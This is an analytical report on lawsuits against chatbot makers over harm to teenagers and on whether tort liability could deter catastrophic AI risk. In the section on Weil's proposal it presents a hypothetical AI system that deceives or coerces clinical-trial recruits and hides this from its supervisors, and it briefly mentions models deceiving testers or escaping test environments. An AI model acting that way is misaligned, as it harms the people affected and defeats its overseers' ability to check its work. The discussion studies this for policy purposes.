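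On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had dealt with the serious mental health problems and could relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases, according to *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* by the digital-rights group Public Knowledge. If a court order had required those restrictions, OpenAI would have had to ask the judge before relaxing them.

### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

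The Raines' suit, or the publicity around it, very likely affected when OpenAI announced its plans, since the company's blog post appeared the same day. The dates are weaker evidence that the suit led OpenAI to build the parental controls. OpenAI said it had already started on them, which is plausible because few companies could design account linking and distress alerts from scratch in five weeks, but the claim also helps the company in court.

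Regulators and lawmakers also put pressure on chatbot companies that autumn. The FTC questioned seven of them in September. On 13 October California's governor signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind children every three hours to take a break. Senators introduced a bill that would have barred companies from offering AI companions to minors.

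Separating the lawsuits from the press coverage and the new laws is partly artificial, because the families' complaints gave reporters and legislators much of their material. A suit can change a product by drawing public attention to a problem, even if the company never fears losing in court. The best evidence of a lawsuit's influence would be internal messages, or an admission like the one R.J. Reynolds made about Joe Camel. OpenAI has made no comparable admission, and it uses the changes in its defence. When eight states sued in October 2026, it pointed to its protections for teenagers and added that no system is perfect, according to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

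### Character.AI's promises after bankruptcy

After Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI introduced a separate, more restrictive model for under-18s and monitoring tools for parents. It ended open-ended chats for minors on 25 November 2025, thirteen months after the suit was filed, six months after Judge Conway allowed it to proceed, and six weeks after SB 243 became law. The lawsuit is a more convincing cause of change here than at OpenAI, because Character.AI was a small company with most of its business at stake, but the timing doesn't rule out other causes, such as SB 243.

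Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

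The states have had mixed success since then. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract left out all nine conditions the states had set for any sale. But at the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of an independent ombudsman to review how any sale would affect users' privacy, according to Nguyen (2026) in *Keeping Kids Safe*. The ombudsman can advise the court but can't block a sale.

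On 2 December, Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a winning bidder for the app and its models and described the new owner as "committed to upholding those standards". A teenager's parents could not enforce this assurance from the seller. If the states had already obtained a consent judgment covering the company's successors, they would have a much stronger case for making the buyer keep the limits.

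### What plaintiffs asked for and what they got

The Raines asked for several specific changes to ChatGPT. In May 2026, the parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose alleged that ChatGPT had given him dangerous advice about drugs. They want the court to make OpenAI withdraw the model he used and pause ChatGPT Health until independent reviewers have examined it (Ticong, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*, 2026). The eight states that sued in October also want court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

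The table compares the main requests with what has happened. The last column gives an estimate of whether each measure would also improve how a developer handles catastrophic risk.

| Request | What has happened | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | OpenAI now estimates users' ages; no known order | None |
| Parental controls | OpenAI added them after the Raines sued; no known order | None |
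| Ending chats about suicide methods | OpenAI has improved refusals and referrals to crisis lines; no known order | Small |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | No known order or agreement | Possibly large, depending on what the monitor may examine |
| Withdrawing a model | OpenAI says the version the student used is no longer available; no known order | Small |
| Pausing ChatGPT Health for independent review | No reported pause or order | Some, as a model for outside review of other products |
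| Locking a dangerous user's account | Temporary order in April 2026 | Some, if it leads to better review of flagged accounts |

### Which measures would reach larger dangers?

Age checks and parental controls change who uses a chatbot and under what conditions, but not how its developer tests the next model.

When OpenAI retrained its default model to handle distress better, the improvement seems to have stayed mostly in the areas it was working on. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* allows a rough test of this, because it compares the default models from 15 August and 3 October 2025 on many kinds of harmful request. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27 to 93 percent on mental health and from 51 to 98 percent on emotional reliance. It rose only from 78 to 83 percent on requests for help with violent wrongdoing, and it fell from 93.3 to 92.5 percent on extremism. The extremism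 score had little room to rise, and such a small drop may mean nothing, but the violence score had plenty of room. These tests cover only what a model writes, so they don't measure whether an agent could escape from a test environment.

Work on long conversations is more promising, because ChatGPT's safeguards are weaker in them and someone seeking help with a weapon could also exploit that weakness by persisting over hundreds of messages. By October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm or suicide. OpenAI could find out whether the improvement carries over to weapons by running the same kind of test on that subject.

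Better review of flagged accounts could help too. The woman in the San Francisco case alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated her former boyfriend's account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it the next day. If that is true, a stricter review process, which Kahn's order did not require, might stop both stalkers and people planning mass violence.

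Rules about testing and record-keeping have the most potential to constrain frontier AI developers. Chapman and colleagues recommend that companies keep the test results behind their public safety claims, along with their reasons for rejecting safer designs. Under such a rule, Northlight would have had to explain in writing why it left out the fix for Pip. If the rule covered every model, it would also cover weapons tests and containment.

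In a case only about children, the company could object that such a rule goes beyond the violation. The states that sued in October have a broader basis for seeking one because they also accuse OpenAI of testing its agents badly, and a settlement could cover both child safety and agent testing. In its later suit, California directly asks for orders on agent testing.

### Objections to these measures

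Age checks collect information about adults as well as children. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that software for estimating age from a face struggles to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old and may work less well for some ethnic groups. They also acknowledge that requiring identity documents excludes people who don't have them. They recommend that companies offer several methods, collect as little data as possible and delete it afterwards. Most ChatGPT users don't have to show a document because OpenAI estimates their age, but to do so the company has to analyse how they use ChatGPT.

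The chats may be a greater privacy risk than the age checks. In November, 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's plan to sell the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Limiting how long companies keep conversations would protect those children and would require no age check if the limit applied to everyone.

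Strict limits could also cut off teenagers who are looking for help. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be at least 1.2 million people of all ages every week, some of whom may have told nobody else. A chatbot that ends the conversation as soon as a teenager mentions suicide might make her feel rejected. The Raines' narrower request covers conversations about methods, and a chatbot could refuse to give those details while connecting the teenager to a crisis line. Alerts to parents are riskier when the trouble is at home. Public Knowledge prefers a separate version for teenagers to shutting them out, and that seems the better default until researchers can compare the results.

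For catastrophic risk, the more serious worry is that lawsuits could divert a company's limited safety staff by rewarding features that a judge or a parent can see. The company might assign its best people to parental controls, leaving fewer to study whether the next model can deceive its testers. Youth-protection suits could make OpenAI's unreleased models more dangerous even if they make ChatGPT safer for children.

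There is little evidence that youth-protection work has drawn resources away from work on other AI risks. As Bernard and Hendrix note, the states accuse OpenAI of failing to keep a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. But OpenAI made its best-known promise of that kind in 2023 and disbanded the team responsible for the work in May 2024, before Garcia filed the first chatbot death case. The two kinds of work also need different people, such as psychiatrists to grade ChatGPT's replies and security specialists to protect model weights, and a large developer can hire more of both.

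Computing power, time before a launch and executives' attention are harder to expand, so some diversion is plausible even at a rich company. Outsiders can't measure that diversion without knowing how a developer divides its safety budget. A settlement could require the company to report the breakdown to its monitor each year, including how much staff time and computing power it uses to test models before release.

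## How much financial pressure the suits can exert

Youth-protection suits could plausibly cost OpenAI billions of dollars. But OpenAI already expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*), and investors have so far covered the gap between its spending and its revenue. Payments of a few billion dollars might persuade the company to treat teenagers differently, but they are unlikely to stop it from training its next model.

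### What a family's case costs

Jurors can add punitive damages to a family's compensation if the company behaved especially badly. The jury in K.G.M.'s case awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation are rarely constitutional, so a plaintiff awarded $3 million in compensation could seldom receive much more than $30 million in total.

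Private suits become a serious expense for a company of OpenAI's size only when there are thousands of them. If each of the 33 cases in San Francisco cost OpenAI as much as K.G.M.'s verdict, the company would owe about $200 million, which is less than it burns in two days. Settlements can be much cheaper. Juul's deal with around 10,000 plaintiffs averaged no more than $170,000 each, although a death usually costs a defendant far more than an addiction.

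Legal bills can be large even if the company wins. Merck, which made the painkiller Vioxx, chose to fight each patient's case separately. It had spent more than $1.2 billion on its defence by November 2007, when it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims.

### How civil penalties multiply

Civil penalties can grow much faster than damages because a state multiplies a fixed maximum by the number of violations, and judges often have to decide what counts as one violation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI and alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. Suppose the number is 30,000. The maximum penalty for OpenAI's failure to check ages would be $10,000 if a judge treated the failure as a single violation, $300 million if the judge counted one violation per child, and $3.6 billion if the judge counted one per child per month for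 a year.

In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 misleading communications by Johnson & Johnson about its pelvic mesh implants. He fined the company $1,250 for each, half the legal maximum, for a total of $344 million. An appeals court later cut the total to $302 million because the state had not proved what the company's sales staff said in conversations with doctors.

This calculation can produce very large sums. Meta warned that it could owe the states $1.4 trillion, though it had an interest in making their claims look absurd, and Ortutay noted that the four states on trial never officially said how much they wanted.

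### From Oregon's demand to a national figure

Oregon is seeking at least $2.035 billion from OpenAI, or roughly $480 for each of the state's 4.3 million or so residents. If every state demanded as much per resident, the total would be about $160 billion. The table shows the same calculation for the sums states have obtained from Meta, using rounded population figures.

| Sum | Total | Per resident | Same rate nationwide |
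|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's settlement, guaranteed part | $12.1 billion | $42 | $14 billion |
| Meta's settlement, maximum | $17.1 billion | $60 | $20 billion |
| New Mexico's awards against Meta | $942 million | $440 | $150 billion |
| Oregon's demand from OpenAI | $2.035 billion | $480 | $160 billion |

Oregon's demand is more plausible because New Mexico won almost as much per resident from Meta in court. But Meta has said it will appeal the jury's part of that award, and the states that settled accepted about a seventh as much per resident, even counting money they may never receive.

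The $160 billion is therefore a rough ceiling on the total of demands like Oregon's, and a poor forecast of what OpenAI will pay. OpenAI would owe that much only if every state sued, asked for as much as Oregon and won all of it. The most the states could receive from Meta was about 1.2 percent of the $1.4 trillion Meta had warned of. The same percentage of $160 billion is about $2 billion. That estimate is probably too low, because the $1.4 trillion was a defendant's worst case and Oregon's figure is an actual demand.

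Applying Meta's rate per resident gives $20 billion, which is a better guide to what a very successful national settlement might bring. OpenAI could argue for less because teenagers have used ChatGPT for only a few years, but the states could point to the deaths alleged in the families' suits.

### What the companies can afford

Meta's $17.1 billion is about 8.5 percent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, or roughly a month's sales. Spread over ten years, it comes to $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of that revenue. Paying over time also lowers the effective cost. If Meta could earn 5 percent interest, it would need to set aside only about $9.7 billion now to cover the $11.66 billion in guaranteed instalments.

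The settlement was still a record. Hong (2026), in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger than the second*, compared it with other large privacy settlements by technology companies over the previous four years. It was more than twelve times the next largest, the $1.4 billion that Meta agreed to pay Texas in 2024, but equalled only 1.17 percent of Meta's market value.

The next table compares a $20 billion settlement with the finances of three frontier developers, although most of the suits so far are against OpenAI. OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's value come from Dina. Anthropic's revenue and cash flow come from *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Google's figures are those of its parent company, Alphabet.

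| Company | Revenue | Cash flow | Value | $20 billion as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $35 billion expected in 2026 | $45 billion outflow expected in 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 1.6% |
| Anthropic | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 | $3.9 billion inflow from operations in the same period | About $1.4 trillion | 1.4% |
| Alphabet | About $403 billion in 2025 | About $73 billion left after investment in 2025 | About $4 trillion in January 2026 | 0.5% |

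Alphabet could pay $20 billion out of a few months' spare cash. OpenAI has no spare cash, so the effect would depend heavily on whether it paid all at once or over several years. Dina reported that OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round in early December and had given investors more time. A $20 billion lump sum would use up that entire round. If OpenAI paid $2 billion a year for ten years, each payment would equal less than 5 percent of its 2026 cash burn.

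Delay also helps OpenAI because its revenue is growing so fast. Oregon's demand equals about 16 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) put at $13.07 billion. It is about 6 percent of the revenue OpenAI expects for 2026 and 2 percent of its forecast for 2027. If that forecast is too optimistic, however, OpenAI could have to pay just when it is struggling to raise money.

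### What insurers have done

Companies normally insure themselves against lawsuits, but insurers have become less willing to cover AI. For years, ordinary liability policies covered losses involving AI because nothing in them excluded it. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that deals with a company's products (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

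It is hard to tell how widely insurers use these exclusions. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force and no replacement cover from insurers licensed under the states' ordinary system. A month later, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

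Much of this concerns businesses that use AI rather than the companies that build it. Frontier developers negotiate their own insurance and don't seem to have much. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the real figure was far lower. Even $300 million would cover only about 15 percent of Oregon's demand. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

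State suits are especially hard to insure against. California law forbids insurers to cover civil penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the Unfair Competition Law, and the state's courts don't allow insurance for punitive damages either.

When insurers exclude AI from their coverage, a developer should be more careful, since it can't pass the cost of a lawsuit on to them. But an insurer that covers a risk has a reason to inspect the company and charge it more if its safeguards are poor. Exclusions remove that reason, and few other outsiders have a financial interest in how a developer tests its models.

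### Investors and lenders

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose significant lawsuits and set money aside for losses that are probable and that they can estimate. In its October 2026 share-sale filing, Anthropic disclosed that the FTC had demanded information about consumer protection and product safety. Franzen reported that Anthropic also disclosed that some agreements with outside model evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims, and warned that losses from a severe AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover.

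These warnings did not deter investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, and its shares opened 34 percent above the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But Anthropic has few young users and faces no known youth-protection suit, so its success is weak evidence of how investors would treat OpenAI.

OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares in June 2026, days before news broke that 42 attorneys general were investigating it (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI now plans to list in 2027, but there is no good evidence that the investigation caused the delay. Dina describes larger worries, including the company's losses and investors' doubts about its $1.25 trillion valuation.

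Share prices usually fall when someone sues a company. In *The Shareholder Wealth Implications of Corporate Lawsuits* (1998), Sanjai Bhagat, John Bizjak and Jeffrey Coles found that defendants lost about 1 percent of their value on average when a suit was filed. One percent of OpenAI's valuation is $12.5 billion, far more than the family cases are likely to cost. However, an average taken from ordinary companies may not apply to a company as unusual as OpenAI.

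A verdict can reduce a company's market value by much more than the damages awarded if investors think it predicts thousands of similar verdicts. In August 2018, a California jury ordered Monsanto, which the German company Bayer had just bought, to pay $289 million to a school groundskeeper with cancer who had used its weedkiller Roundup. Bayer's shares fell by more than 10 percent on the next trading day. The loss in market value was many times the size of the award because thousands of other people were also suing.

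OpenAI depends on investors' money, so their opinions affect it more than they affect Meta or Google. It also has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. If lawsuits added one percentage point to the interest on a hypothetical $50 billion of debt, OpenAI would pay an extra $500 million a year. That is more than twice what the 33 San Francisco cases would cost in total if each ended in a verdict as large as K.G.M.'s.

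### When is it cheaper to pay?

Suppose the fix that Northlight left out of Pip would have reduced its revenue by $40 million a year. If leaving it out creates a 10 percent chance each year of a $300 million payout, the expected cost is $30 million a year, and a company that cares only about money will leave it out. If the chance rises to 20 percent, the expected cost is $60 million a year, and the same company will include the fix.

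A payment therefore changes conduct only if the company can avoid the next one by behaving better. Meta owes its guaranteed instalments however it treats teenagers, so the incentive to improve has to come from the court-enforced limits and the suits that families are still bringing. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who stayed out of the deal, called it a "weak payoff attempt", according to *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement* (Eastman, 2026). He is not neutral, but the slide about accepting a fine suggests that at least some Meta employees had thought of penalties that way.

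Research on ordinary products gives moderate support to the idea that liability encourages safer design. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers facing different liability costs. Up to a point, higher costs went with more research and more new products, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products for safety. At very high costs, the relationship reversed. The study couldn't show directly that the new products were safer.

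Other evidence is less encouraging. A 1994 law barred most suits against makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), found that accidents became less likely after a plane passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue. A distressed 15-year-old is much less able than a pilot to protect herself, so this finding probably applies less to chatbots.

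*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, argues more broadly that customers and regulators already push the makers of widely sold products towards safety, while the legal costs of a suit can be as large as the sum the victim receives. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because regulation is still limited and a parent can't easily judge how a chatbot will behave after four months of conversation.

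The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they consider AI socially useful. He still expects negligence suits to push companies towards better testing, as he thinks they did in computer security.

### Big companies and small ones

Defence costs don't rise in proportion to a company's revenue, so they burden small companies most. Suppose it costs $20 million to take one state's suit through trial. Ten such suits would cost $200 million, which is about 0.6 percent of OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue but twice the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million a year. Losing insurance also hurts the start-up more, because it has less money to cover a loss and its customers may require it to have insurance.

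Damages and penalties partly offset this advantage. A company with more young users will probably injure more of them, and a state can count more violations against it. Plaintiffs' lawyers also prefer defendants who can pay. A small company might respond by keeping minors out or selling itself to a larger rival, and either choice would leave more of the teenage market to companies that can afford lawyers.

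### Does the pressure reach frontier training?

A large company can often escape liability by leaving the part of the market that produces the lawsuits. After several medical implants failed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, patients sued DuPont and other big chemical companies that had supplied the materials. The suppliers earned very little from implants, so several stopped selling to implant makers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of medical implants then fell sharply, but they found no significant effect on the suppliers' patenting of new polymers.

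Bayer did something similar with Roundup. In 2021 it announced that it would replace the herbicide glyphosate in products for American home gardeners, who had brought most of the claims. It said its only reason was to manage the risk of litigation, and it kept selling glyphosate to farmers.

A frontier developer could likewise restrict or end teenagers' access to its chatbot and still train the same models for everyone else. OpenAI would lose some future customers, but its recent growth has come mainly from businesses, and its sales to them more than doubled, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

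The suits have shown little sign so far of slowing frontier development. OpenAI's spending sped up in the second half of 2026, just as states were preparing to sue it, and its cash burn for the year will be about 80 percent higher than it had forecast. In November, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI. Youth-protection suits are an unlikely reason for either, since no known suit of that kind names the company.

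A much larger bill could force OpenAI to cut spending, but not necessarily on the most dangerous work. Deutscher notes that the company has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres. Such contracts can be hard to escape. Anthropic warns in its filing that its own contracts can require payment for years, even for computing capacity it doesn't use. A developer that suddenly ran short of cash might find it easier to cut staff than computing power, and those cuts would include people who test its models.

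## Why damages for past injuries under-deter catastrophes

A company worth $500 billion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that large. Youth-protection suits don't solve this problem, because they make a company pay for harm it has already done to children, not for the larger risks it takes. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks courts could solve it by making developers pay heavy damages for near misses. But most teenagers' deaths linked to chatbots would be poor candidates for such damages, because a company can prevent such deaths without making a catastrophe any less likely.

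### How liability is supposed to work

When a developer releases a risky model, it keeps the profits, but many of the people the model might harm are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Economists call such harm a negative externality. If the developer expects to pay for all the harm, it will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and it will hold a model back if the likely harm outweighs the profit. A good liability rule works through this expectation, so it could change what developers do even if nobody ever won a case under it.

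A government could tax the risk instead, as some governments tax carbon. Weil (2024) explains why he prefers lawsuits in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Officials can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide fairly well, but nobody can trace a flood to a particular car. With AI, officials can't yet measure how much danger one model adds, but a victim can often identify the system that hurt her and the company that built it.

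### What goes wrong when the harm is enormous

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it can't pay what a court would award. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan shows how this distorts decisions. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in one of two ways. One carries a 1 percent chance of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent chance of $5 trillion. If the developer must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

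Insurance raises the limit, but not by much. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US agencies use when they weigh regulations, that would cover about 1,000 deaths.

A company that has already caused a disaster may even become more reckless. Suppose a developer learns that its model has done more damage than the company can pay for, and that the trial is two years away. Ramakrishnan points out that the developer might gamble on a faster, riskier launch. A successful launch could earn enough to save the company, and if it failed, the shareholders would lose little more than they already stood to lose.

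The very worst disasters might leave no working court to hear a claim, and there is usually no injured person who could bring one before the disaster happens.

Even a victim who survives to sue a solvent company may struggle to prove negligence. She has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented her injury, but nobody knows how to make the most capable models reliably safe. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer would probably owe nothing if it ran all the usual tests and a criminal still got round its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. He compares this to a car accident case, in which a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians.

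Ramakrishnan thinks Weil exaggerates this problem. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and a court could treat the release of an AI model the same way. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. That argument might well lead a jury to ask why the company had released the model at all.

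### A worked example

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so it expects to pay at most 0.001 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion a year. Other people bear the rest, at least $9.5 billion a year.

Suppose better containment would cost $2 billion a year and halve the risk. It would spare society $5 billion a year in expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But it would save the company only $0.25 billion a year, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy it.

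A court could add the missing $9.5 billion a year to the damages for a smaller, related incident. If one such near miss reaches court every ten years, the award has to cover ten years of the gap, or about $95 billion in punitive damages on top of the victims' compensation. If the court based that sum on the risk the company had been running, better containment would halve the punitive damages. This would save the company about $5 billion a year, so it would buy the containment.

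The necessary award depends heavily on how often near misses happen.

| One near miss reaches court every | Punitive damages needed each time | Could the company pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Year | $9.5 billion | Yes |
| 10 years | $95 billion | Yes, with about a fifth of its value |
| 50 years | $475 billion | Barely |
| 100 years | $950 billion | No |

If the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year and a near miss happens once a decade, there are on average 100 near misses for every catastrophe, but nobody knows the real ratio for AI. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, he thinks punitive damages are unlikely to make developers reduce the most extreme risks.

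### What Weil proposes

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes combining punitive damages for near misses with strict liability and compulsory insurance. Under this proposal, courts would treat training and releasing unpredictable, hard-to-control models as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, which carries strict liability, as do blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger.

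His main example of a near miss is a clinical trial. An AI system has to recruit people to test a risky drug and can't find enough of them honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The system was clearly not doing what its users wanted, and they were lucky to learn this from a drug trial rather than something much worse. If the jury decides that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm is $2 billion, and each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

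To reach such a figure, jurors would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the release. Expert witnesses could help by testing whether the system was capable of causing various catastrophes and how likely it was to try. The experts would disagree, probably by a lot. Weil replies that a regulator deciding how strict to be also has to estimate the danger, at least roughly, and has less evidence because the system hasn't failed yet.

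The insurance requirement is meant for executives who don't believe in the danger and so wouldn't fear the damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that without such a check, the developers that most underestimate their models' risks will be the most eager to release them. Under Weil's plan, a developer would need more cover as its models gained dangerous capabilities, and it would have to persuade an insurer with its own money at stake. But insurers have been asking to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, and state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of these requests, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A developer that could neither buy cover nor raise enough money to insure itself would have to keep its model off the market, so the requirement could in practice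 ban the most capable models.

### Why judges are unlikely to adopt it

Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer that took reasonable care but still released a dangerous model would have shown neither.

The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court threw out $145 million in punitive damages that a Utah couple had won on top of $1 million in compensation. The couple had sued their insurer for refusing to settle claims against them after a fatal car crash. The decision usually keeps punitive damages below ten times the compensation, but it allows exceptions when especially bad conduct causes only a small financial loss. It also bars states from using punitive damages to punish a company for conduct unlike the conduct that hurt the plaintiff.

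Punitive damages of nine times compensation would give the participants in Weil's clinical trial a total of $90 million, less than 5 percent of the $2 billion he wants the company to pay. At the same ratio, a $95 billion award in the worked example would require a near miss that had already done more than $10 billion of harm.

Some precedent does support Weil. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages in a case with only $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the company suing it millions if it had worked. In a 2007 case brought by a smoker's widow, however, the Court ruled that jurors may consider the danger to other people when they judge how badly a company behaved, but may not punish it directly for harming them. That limit would apply to nearly all the victims of a catastrophe, because they would be outside the lawsuit.

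Weil doesn't expect judges to make the change. He told AXRP that courts had not followed Polinsky and Shavell, who argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for cases where a wrongdoer escapes paying. A state legislature could remove the recklessness requirement, and he thinks the clear warning a statute gives might satisfy the Supreme Court. That is uncertain because the Court's limits also bind legislatures.

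### The case for rules in advance

Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability law would be enough. Lawsuits can reward a company for not studying its product, a problem Wagner describes. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for frontier AI because society relies on the developers themselves to discover what their newest models can do. Near-miss damages might make the problem worse, since plaintiffs could use a developer's own estimate of catastrophic risk to calculate what it owed.

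Liability can also reward the more dangerous choice. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, its logs may help the victim of a cyberattack prove that the attacker used that model. If the developer publishes the model's weights, so that anyone can run a copy, the victim may never be able to prove it. Under strict liability, this gives the developer a reason to publish. Ramakrishnan notes that under a negligence rule, the developer also has to consider that a jury might find publication careless.

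He thinks negligence has a similar advantage when a company faces bankruptcy. The developer choosing between a $1 trillion and a $5 trillion disaster might owe nothing if it took the safer option and a jury found that decision reasonable. It would then have a reason to be careful even though it could never pay the full damages, and its lawyers could make that case to its executives. Weil's punitive damages are meant to give the developer such a reason too, but they work only if near misses occur and courts allow very large awards.

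In 2024 Ramakrishnan suggested that detailed AI regulation might be premature. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, with officials or independent experts checking that they do. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are also sceptical of relying on lawsuits and insurers. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, are more moderate and would apply different liability rules to different uses and harms.

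Weil answers that nobody knows what the rules should require. A regulator can make companies adopt established safety practices but can't easily make them invent better ones. A company that expects to pay for its risks has a reason to keep looking for them. He accepts that liability won't be enough if near misses are rare. It also can't deal with a developer whose release pushes a rival into a careless launch, because the rival's victims could hardly sue the first company.

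For now, Ramakrishnan has the better argument about catastrophes. Weil's approach depends on legal changes that he doesn't expect courts to make, and on near misses that may never happen. A duty to test and report would be useful even if no such case reached a jury, and would give jurors better evidence if one did.

### Is a teenager's death a near miss?

Weil has devised a test that can help answer this. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), he asks whether the precautions that would have protected the plaintiff would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, the "elasticity" is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. His formula for a plaintiff's punitive damages is:

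S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensation the developer could expect to owe everyone it injures. EP is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury, and EA is the average elasticity for all the injuries.

Suppose Northlight uses one model for both Pip and an agent that does office work, and N is $1 billion. Teenagers harmed by Pip and businesses harmed by the agent each account for half the compensation. If the elasticity is 0.02 for the teenagers and 0.5 for the businesses, the average is 0.26. The teenagers would share $1 billion × 0.5 × (0.02 ÷ 0.26), or about $38 million. The businesses would share the other $962 million.

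The formula only divides the $1 billion between cases. If teenagers brought the only suits, they would receive all of it, however weak the connection between their injuries and a catastrophe. A court would therefore first have to decide whether the connection was strong enough to justify any such award.

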